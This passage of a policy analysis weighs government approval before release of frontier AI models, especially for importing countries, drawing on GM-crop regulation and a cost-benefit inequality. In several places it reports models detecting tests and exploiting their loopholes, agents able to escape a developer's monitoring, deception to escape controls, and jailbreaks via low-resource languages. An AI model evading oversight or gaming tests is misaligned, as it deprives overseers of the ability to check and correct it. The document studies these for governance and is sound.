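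| New York, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Nobody in advance |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Nobody in advance |
| European Union, since August 2025 | Document every general-purpose model; test the largest and report serious incidents | Nobody in advance; the Commission can later order a withdrawal |

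The three state laws all require large developers to write down how they will manage severe risks, publish the document and report serious incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around this approach. It takes little work from governments because the companies write the frameworks, and a ministry in any country can read the published versions for free. But the incident reports go to American state officials, who have no duty to share them with governments such as Ghana's or Indonesia's.

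How much such laws cover depends on their definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a federal draft. The state laws count a model deceiving its developer to escape controls as a critical safety incident, but the federal draft does not. A foreign regulator would find this kind of failure the hardest to discover alone.

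The EU requires more, though developers can still launch a model without waiting for approval. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks and protect it from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and, if other measures fall short, make them restrict or withdraw a model.

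### Bills that would create a formal gate

Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the seed procedure because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The bill would also give the practice the statutory basis that the June order lacked. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations to verify safety.

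The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before staff or the public use them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that fails the government's standards. Regulators could also impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight of AI research, which would let them forbid fully automated AI development. Jacobs presents the bill as a minimum that states may exceed (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once, but most of the rest would take 18 months. At the pace of 2026, developers would release several generations of models in that time.

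Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. He also asked for protection against political favouritism. His November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* goes further, calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to stop risky training. Under the plan, a company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they govern. Anthropic could comply with such rules more easily than a small competitor, but the plan would slow Anthropic's own research, so self-interest does not fully explain it.

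A formal approval requirement would still need people to run it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one blueprint for federal rules, warns that the requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", referring to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing office. The United States could thus face the kind of shortage that the Protocol's reviews found in poor countries' biosafety offices. The institute thinks that, because there are only about five frontier developers to cover, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

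### India's permission rule of March 2024

India, an importer of AI, briefly tried to require government permission for some models. On 1 March 2024 its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology advised online platforms to obtain the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users AI models that were "under-testing" or "unreliable". Platforms also had to label the output as possibly wrong and report within 15 days on the steps they had taken. About a week earlier, officials had publicly accused Google of breaking Indian law after its chatbot Gemini answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

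The advisory left out nearly everything a company would need to comply. It did not define an unreliable model, although every language model makes mistakes. It specified no tests, application form or deadline for an answer. Lawyers doubted that the ministry could create a licensing system by advisory, since no statute provided for one. Founders of Indian start-ups complained that only large companies could afford to wait for permission. On 4 March the junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the rule was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups.

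On 15 March the ministry replaced the first advisory with a new one that dropped the need for permission but kept the labelling requirement. The permission rule had lasted two weeks, during which models already on the market remained available.

The committee that approved India's genetically modified eggplant had a law, a dossier and years of trial results when a minister set its approval aside. The technology ministry had none of these for AI, so it would have had nothing to assess if a company had applied. A narrower rule might have survived. The ministry could have asked the largest platforms to submit test results in Hindi and a few other Indian languages before the general election that spring, and given itself 30 days to object, though it would still have needed staff who could interpret the results.

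India has since avoided permission rules and left release decisions to developers. The ministry's November 2025 guidelines rely mainly on existing law, and amended internet rules that took effect in February 2026 require platforms to label synthetic media and remove unlawful content within three hours of an order.

### Blocks on Grok and Vietnam's new law

Governments that cannot review a model beforehand can still block a service that causes visible harm. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok often complied, and some of the images showed minors. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so the next day. Malaysia's communications regulator had already written to the companies and considered their reliance on user complaints inadequate. The Philippines blocked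 Grok the following week.

The blocks were short. The Philippines restored access on 21 January and Malaysia on 23 January, after the companies promised further safeguards. Indonesia followed on 1 February, on condition that the companies kept their promises. It is hard to say how much credit the three governments deserve, because British and European regulators were pressing the same companies, and X had announced restrictions on image editing by mid-January.

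An official with a phone could test for this without a laboratory, by asking the model for an undressed image and asking again after the company claimed to have fixed the problem. That official could not have found out whether the model would help someone write malicious software or behave differently during a test. Blocking a model after release also comes too late to protect people whose undressed images it has already produced.

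Blocking an AI service does not stop people from using a model they can run themselves. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the model's trained parameters.

Vietnam's National Assembly passed a permanent AI law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Providers classify their systems as high, medium or low risk and must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of any that are high or medium risk. A high-risk system must pass a compliance assessment before it is used. For systems on a list that the prime minister approves, a recognised outside body must certify the result. Providers of other high-risk systems may do the assessment themselves.

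This requires approval before release for certain uses, such as a system that helps doctors make decisions, more than for the general-purpose model underneath. That suits Vietnam's limited resources, because assessors can compare a diagnostic tool's answers with Vietnamese patients' records but are unlikely to be able to measure everything a frontier model can do. The main weakness is that providers classify their own products, so a company that rates its product as medium-risk avoids the assessment unless someone at the ministry notices. South Korea, which has far more technical staff, chose lighter duties. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires safety measures for the largest models and a local representative from big foreign companies, but not prior approval.

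### Who has people to test a model

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists seven governments that had set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies by early 2025: Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Such institutes test models, develop test methods and advise ministers. India announced one in January 2025 as a network of universities and research centres. Britain's is the largest, with more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year by its own account.

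The international network of institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya was the only developing country. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a more accurate name because the network compares test methods and does not approve AI systems. More countries have a say in the *International AI Safety Report*, a yearly summary of the science whose advisory panel has members from Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. But the report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on AI in general, so a ministry cannot use it as an assessment of a particular model.

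Demand for testing may still be low in many importing countries. Bengio and colleagues estimate that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while use across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably remains below 10 per cent. A country with few users has less to lose from a bad model, so its government has less reason to hire testers. The government also has less influence over developers, and it may lack testers when use grows.

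Of all local conditions, language is the one a distant developer's tests are least likely to cover. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) showed that OpenAI's GPT-4 complied with harmful requests 79 per cent of the time when they were translated into languages such as Zulu, which have little text available for training, against less than 1 per cent in English. That model is now obsolete, and developers know about the weakness. But *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong and colleagues, 2025), a review of nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024, found that safety research still concentrates heavily on English.

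The network ran its own test, led by Singapore, and published the results in June 2025 and again as a paper in January 2026. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes how nine members, including Kenya, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, among them Kiswahili, Malay, Telugu and Farsi. The testers translated over 6,000 prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards. The safeguards worked somewhat less well outside English, and least well against the tricks. Automated graders also disagreed with human reviewers at times, so a cheap test that uses one AI model to grade another can miss failures in a language the grader handles badly. Both models were already ageing, so the gap may be a different size in the best current ones.

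A small ministry could run a test of this sort, and its staff have an advantage over a laboratory in San Francisco because they speak the language. The exercise used roughly 600 prompts per language. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each answer, marking one model takes 20 hours, and adding a second reviewer to catch mistakes doubles the reviewing time. Translating the prompts would take longer, but the ministry could reuse them for every later model. Neighbouring countries that speak Kiswahili could also share the work, much as Ghana used Nigeria's cowpea trials.

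Dangerous capabilities are much harder to test. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's statement that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, and note that small changes in wording can alter a model's score. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Scholefield's group proposes a treaty under which a network of institutes would audit models trained with more than a set amount of computation and could pause their development. Countries would then not each have to repeat the audits. But most of the computers are in the United States and China, so an importing country would depend on those governments to report when a company crossed the threshold.

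### How much outside reviewers can see

Even the best-equipped reviewers depend on what a developer lets them see. METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which its models pursue aims that their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It had much less confidence in the safeguards and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

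Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator in Manila or Nairobi who read only the published report, however carefully, would therefore have formed too favourable a view. Even with their training and access, METR's staff could not be confident that their methods would detect a higher risk.

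METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, also tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Over three weeks, two researchers with deep access found several ways an agent could escape monitoring. They also learned that, when they started, the company was not monitoring one major type of training run. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. Nobody could have found these problems from a safety framework or a model's answers, because the faults were in the company's internal systems.

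Developers have begun to open those systems to a few outsiders. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study how AI models behave. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays. Each company chose its assessors and could presumably end the arrangement, whereas a biosafety authority can refuse a crop if the developer withholds data. Importing governments take part in neither scheme. They could ask to receive the same reports on the same day as American officials, which would burden the developers very little.

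### Trade rules and trade threats

The food safety agreements used to strike down Mexico's maize ban do not cover chatbots. A model that people use over the internet is probably a service in trade law, and the World Trade Organization's services agreement, unlike the food safety agreements, does not require governments to base restrictions on a risk assessment. A government that blocked an AI service would need to check what access it had promised foreign providers, and might have to defend the block under the exceptions for public order or health.

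Newer agreements restrict what a regulator can demand before a sale. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids governments to require access to a company's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of importing or selling software. Regulators may still demand the code for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against leaks. The Trans-Pacific trade agreement (CPTPP), whose members include Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and Vietnam, has a similar ban for mass-market software. Neither text mentions a model's trained parameters, so a company and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether the ban covers them. A regulator can avoid this dispute by asking for test results and an account for querying the model, both of which a small team could use.

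American threats may matter more than treaty text. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That August he threatened tariffs, and limits on exports of American chips, against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminate against American technology companies. A country that wants to build its own data centres has good reason to take the chip threat seriously. Malaysia signed a trade agreement with Washington in October 2025 that included promises on digital trade, yet it blocked Grok 11 weeks later. Few governments would defend sexual images of children, and a short block on one product threatened little trade. By contrast, a rule that held back every frontier model until a Malaysian office had approved it would affect the largest American companies at once.

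The United States wants importing countries to buy American AI and objects when their rules get in the way, but in June it cut off their users with 90 minutes' notice. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that some foreign governments had begun to doubt they could depend on the United States for AI. Those governments can turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese, which no exporter can switch off. But their own regulators cannot recall a model running on thousands of local machines either.

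## How far the comparison between modified crops and AI models holds

Several researchers have looked to older approval regimes for guidance on AI, mostly those for medicines, gene technology and dangerous pathogens in rich countries that regulate their own industries. Their work explains what approval before release needs to work, but it is less useful to a country that imports both the product and the safety evidence.

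### Lessons from medicines, gene technology and pathogens

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine how the US Food and Drug Administration approves new medicines, a model that several American proposals for AI copy. They define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to stop a product based on the results. Companies then test more than they would choose to, and they have reason to stay on good terms with the regulator because their future profits depend on products that still need approval. Most of the expense comes from the trials, not the official decision.

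Approval before sale works for medicines because a molecule stays the same from one patient to the next, relatively few companies can develop one, and doctors and insurers make an unapproved drug hard to sell. Regulators also know the usual dangers, such as liver damage, and can estimate from large trials how often they occur. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet. The two main obstacles they see are that tests and release limits would be hard to enforce and that catastrophic harm has no established warning signs. But they do not rule out requiring approval before release. The American drug law of 1906 only let officials inspect medicines and remove them from sale. Officials gained the power to refuse a medicine in advance in the 1930s, after advances in pharmacology and some public crises.

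Carpenter's earlier essay, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), suggested that governments may find AI rules easier to reverse than rules in other areas, so they could learn by trying them. The joint paper adds that a catastrophe during the learning period might be hard to recover from.

The essay *Genetically Modified Organisms*, which Stanford University lists among its publications, calls modified crops a precautionary tale for AI governance. Its summary describes a technology that was developed with American public money and by American companies, that most scientists consider safe, and that some commentators still fear could cause a planet-wide catastrophe. The comparison works well for the politics, since scientists' confidence did little to settle disputes over the crops in India, Kenya or the Philippines, but it works poorly for safety because AI researchers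 have no similar agreement that the most capable models are safe.

Yusoff's *Regulating High-Risk Technologies* argues that Australia should base its AI law on its Gene Technology Act of 2000 instead of the European Union's AI Act. The Australian law forbids anyone to make, breed, supply or possess a modified organism except in categories that it permits. It applies as soon as someone uses gene technology, so it covers research as well as finished products. An independent regulator assesses the risks without considering economic benefits. IDM's *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years* objects that the government's AI proposals would instead let developers decide whether their systems are high-risk.

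Yusoff is right that a company should not classify its own product, but the rule against counting benefits is harder to defend because it would stop a regulator from weighing a modified eggplant against the heavily sprayed one it replaces. Some governments are also moving away from regulating crops by how breeders made them. The Breakthrough Institute's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations* reports that the European Parliament has approved lighter treatment for many gene-edited plants and that the US Department of Agriculture is considering replacing rules from the 1980s. The institute favours such changes. Still, a broad rule that governments relax as they gain experience may suit AI too.

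Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023), in *Catching bugs*, studied the Federal Select Agent Program, under which most American laboratories need a government licence to hold any pathogen or toxin on an official list. The licence covers research, and federal inspectors check compliance. By 2016, when roughly 300 organisations were registered, the programme had suspended or revoked about 10 licences. This suggests that inspectors found serious breaches, but it doesn't show how many accidents they prevented. The paper's favourable verdict on the programme also relies partly on interviews with three former inspectors.

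The programme's main weakness is its list, which omits pathogens that nobody has engineered yet. FAS, an American science policy organisation, compares this to searching under a streetlight because it is the easiest place to look. Anderson-Samways and Acharya therefore recommend combining checklists with case-by-case assessment, as Canada does, and requiring licences for high-risk AI development. They add that governments may need to slow development until risk assessments become reliable.

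Little of this work is about importing countries. Carpenter and Ezell treat countries with weaker rules mainly as places where developers might escape regulation. Anderson-Samways and Acharya compare the United States with Britain and Canada, which license their own laboratories. Yusoff writes about a country that gets its frontier models from abroad, but that country has two decades of experience and expert committees that most poor countries lack.

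### Where AI models differ from seeds

Smuggled soybeans spread in southern Brazil because farmers could save and resow the seed, but people can copy an AI model only if they have its trained parameters. If they use it through the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did with its Fable 5 model in June 2026. No government could withdraw a crop that quickly once it was growing on thousands of farms. An approval process that treats hosted and downloadable models alike will therefore be too strict for hosted models or too lax for downloadable ones.

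Updates make it harder to define what a regulator has approved. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said its safeguards would pass queries on some topics to a less capable model. A developer could therefore make a product much more dangerous by changing a filter, without retraining the model. Carpenter and Ezell point out that customers can also change a model by training it further or building other software around it.

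An AI permit would have to cover the model and its safeguards together. Requiring new approval for every change would be a mistake, since developers need to close loopholes quickly. A permit could let them tighten safeguards freely but require notice before they loosen any. Some changes would improve a safeguard in one way and weaken it in another, such as a new filter that blocks fewer harmless questions but lets through a few harmful ones.

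The Cartagena Protocol's consent procedure starts with a shipment across a border, but someone in Nairobi can use a model on an American server without anyone shipping anything. An importing country would have to regulate the offer of the service to its residents. It could enforce the rules through app stores, payment companies and internet providers, though determined users can get around all three. A broad law like Australia's would help with the legal definition because it covers supply and possession, but it would not make those users easier to find.

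The comparison with crops holds best for local conditions, because some evidence about an AI model applies everywhere and some has to be local, as with Ghana's cowpea. A model that can write malicious software in California can do so anywhere, but people who speak Kiswahili need to check its medical advice in that language. Foreign evidence about a crop stays valid longer, though, because the inserted gene is stable, whereas a developer can change a model the week after a foreign laboratory tests it.

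Import approval also comes too late to address risks that arise inside the developer. Anthropic reports that its engineers used Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to help with software migrations before the models were released. Seed companies also use their products before sale, but in glasshouses and confined plots that national law can regulate. Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug usually sits on a shelf and harms nobody, while thieves could steal a model and run it. They therefore ask whether governments should require approval for large training runs or data centres, which only the country where the developer works can do.

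The worst case is also larger for AI. In the crop cases, the best-documented losses were economic, and the ecological harms that people feared would mostly have taken years to spread. In *Check Before Launch*, written for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) names bioweapons and sophisticated cyberattacks as the main dangers of frontier models, though he considers catastrophic results still theoretical. Refusing a model protects a country less than refusing a seed does, because an attacker abroad can use the model against it.

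Reviewers may not know what to look for. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial testing of AI with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices because nobody had imagined one.

### 270 days in the life of a model

If a country had applied the Protocol's 270-day limit to Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, and had received each file on the model's release date, its regulator would have had until 21 August 2026 to decide on Opus 4.5, which came out on 24 November 2025, and until 2 November 2026 to decide on Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and its November announcement give the dates of the larger models that followed.

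| Later model | Release in 2026 | Days after Opus 4.5 | Days after Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 73 | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 143 | 70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 185 | 112 |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 197 | 124 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 242 | 169 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 281 | 208 |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 350 | 277 |

Five larger models came out within 270 days of Opus 4.5, and at least five within 270 days of Opus 4.6. The mid-sized Sonnet models add two to each count. None of the larger models came out within 60 days of either release, but one came out within 90 days of each. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model itself, so the wait would be about as long as the gap between releases.

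A nine-month review would delay each model, but models could still reach users at the same rate if the developer filed each one as soon as it was ready and the regulator reviewed them in parallel. On 21 August the regulator would have been reviewing at least five other models from one company alone. Nine months is short for a crop that takes years to develop, as India's eggplant did.

Developers can shorten the wait for approval by giving reviewers access to a model before launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that American and British government testers, among others, spent thousands of hours testing the model's safeguards in the weeks before its release. A Zambian or Bangladeshi ministry is less likely to get early access, so its review would probably start on launch day.

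### A simple test of whether a gate pays

A simple inequality can show when a delay is worthwhile. The numbers here are invented for illustration. A gate pays when

p × d × L > t × b

p is the chance that the product would cause serious harm, d is the chance that the review catches the problem in time, and L is the loss avoided. On the other side, t is the delay in months and b is the benefit people lose each month. For a new AI model, b includes only its improvement over the models people already have.

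Suppose a product has a 2% chance of causing a loss equal to 1,000 months of its benefits, and review delays it by nine months. A weak review that catches 10% of harmful products avoids an expected loss of two months of benefits, which is less than the nine lost to delay. A good review that catches 60% avoids an expected loss of 12 months, so it is worth the delay. The break-even detection rate is 45%. Two countries with identical laws and deadlines could therefore get opposite results because one has better reviewers.

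| Loss avoided (L) | Gain with d = 0.1 | Gain with d = 0.6 | Detection needed to justify a cost of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Impossible |
| 1,000 | 2 | 12 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 120 | 0.045 |

Even a perfect review cannot justify nine months' delay if the possible loss is small, but almost any review can if the loss is very large. Anyone who wants a delay can therefore easily abuse the test by assuming a bigger catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the most restrictive response merely because someone can imagine the end of the world.

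A shorter review can be better even if it catches fewer problems. With L at 1,000, a two-month review that catches 30 per cent of problems gains 6 and loses 2, for a net gain of 4. A nine-month review that catches 60 per cent has a net gain of only 3. Each extra month has to raise the detection rate by at least five percentage points to be worthwhile.

Some people may get the product without approval, as Brazil's soybean farmers did. If a quarter of the harm comes from copies that escape review, the good review's gain falls from 12 to 9, which only equals the loss from delay. If half the harm escapes, the gain is 6, less than the loss. This assumes that everyone who obeys the law waits the full nine months, and it ignores the benefits of illegal use. In Brazil the smugglers also benefited from the crop, which made the loss from delay smaller. With AI, people planning to do harm would be especially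 eager to avoid review, so a larger share of the harm than of the benefit would probably escape it.

Requiring approval in a single importing country does badly on this test if the main danger is an attack from abroad. If nine tenths of the harm can reach the country anyway, the gain falls to 1.2 against a cost of 9. Requiring approval makes more sense for harm that happens where people use the model, such as bad medical advice in a local language.

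Nobody knows p or L for frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell use the economist Frank Knight's idea of uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. The detection rate is easier to measure. A government could give its reviewers models with planted faults and count the faults they find. The result would still overstate how well reviewers detect faults that nobody thought to plant. The test also leaves out safe products that the regulator wrongly refuses.

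### Design choices for an AI gate

Under the Protocol's default rule, a seed stays out if the importing government does not respond. The same rule makes sense for models whose parameters anyone could download, because nobody can undo their release. A government could let hosted services launch unless it objects within 60 days, and keep the power to withdraw them later. But this second rule would favour closed models and push importing countries towards services that a foreign company or government can switch off. A hosted model can also do permanent harm before anyone stops it.

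Sexton recommends putting time limits on decisions to block or release a model, so that governments can reverse them. A refusal could lapse after 90 days unless the regulator renewed it with reasons. But a deadline does not give the regulator more expertise, and an office with two reviewers and five open files may approve or refuse everything as the date approaches.

Even rich countries are short of reviewers for AI. Sexton puts the annual budget of the American government's AI testing office at 15 million dollars and says it needs at least 100 million. For comparison, Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. A low-capacity state would have to limit its approval requirement to a few products or a few questions.

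Reliance would let a ministry accept foreign results on whether a model helps people build weapons or break into computers, and spend its own time on local languages and uses. The danger, as with the cowpea in Ghana and Nigeria, is that countries using the same results share any gaps in them. Carpenter and Ezell also worry that uniform rules would prevent governments from learning from one another's experiments. Yet they consider common minimum standards much more important for AI than for medicines, because AI's risks spread easily across borders.

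Countries could also pool their testing. A developer might ignore a request for access from one ministry in a country with few paying users, but would find it harder to refuse ten governments that share a language. A joint laboratory could keep its test questions secret. However, if West Africa's experience with the cowpea is a guide, pooling would save money on tests but not lead to a joint approval. The laboratory would also need steady funding, which donors may withdraw.

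A regulator could charge the developer for tests and choose the laboratory itself, as a ministry could for modified seed. Sexton warns that private auditors paid by developers could become rubber stamps, and this arrangement would remove much of that risk. But few groups can test a frontier model thoroughly, and they need the developer's cooperation to see its internal systems. A laboratory that published harsh findings might get less help the next time. A high fee could also persuade a developer to skip a small country.

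Conditional release lets a regulator gather evidence while some people use the product. Sexton would give defenders of critical infrastructure access first, so they could fix weaknesses before attackers had the same tools. In the inequality, early access reduces the benefit lost during the review. If early users got a third of the monthly benefit, a nine-month delay would lose six months' worth of benefit instead of nine.

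But regulators often fail to enforce the conditions, as with Bangladesh's eggplant labels. Even the American drug regulator struggles with this. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of medicines approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. If a permit expired unless the developer filed its results, the developer would bear the consequences of delay.

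If the country where a developer works had to approve its models, officials there could inspect the company's internal systems, control use before release and protect people in countries without a regulator. The American suspension of Fable 5 is the strongest argument against trusting home-country approval. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It believed the order rested on a method of bypassing the model's safeguards that had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

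Anthropic had a product to defend, but Sexton makes a similar complaint from outside the company. He writes that another company discovered the bypass and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, faced no such order. Carpenter suggested in 2024 that AI laboratories might eventually monitor one another, and this episode shows why an impartial official needs to check reports by one company about another.

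The government that regulates exports also has little reason to test for harm abroad. It is unlikely to pay for safety tests in Kiswahili or Bengali, and it may use access as a bargaining tool. In its guide to the June order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would make it easier to cut off one country at a time.

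An exporting country could reduce these problems by giving importing governments its test results and reasons when it makes a decision. But Sexton also wants the intelligence services involved in reviews, and they would keep some of the evidence secret. Importing governments would then have to trust a decision they could not fully check. They would also still need their own tests for harms that depend on local language and use.
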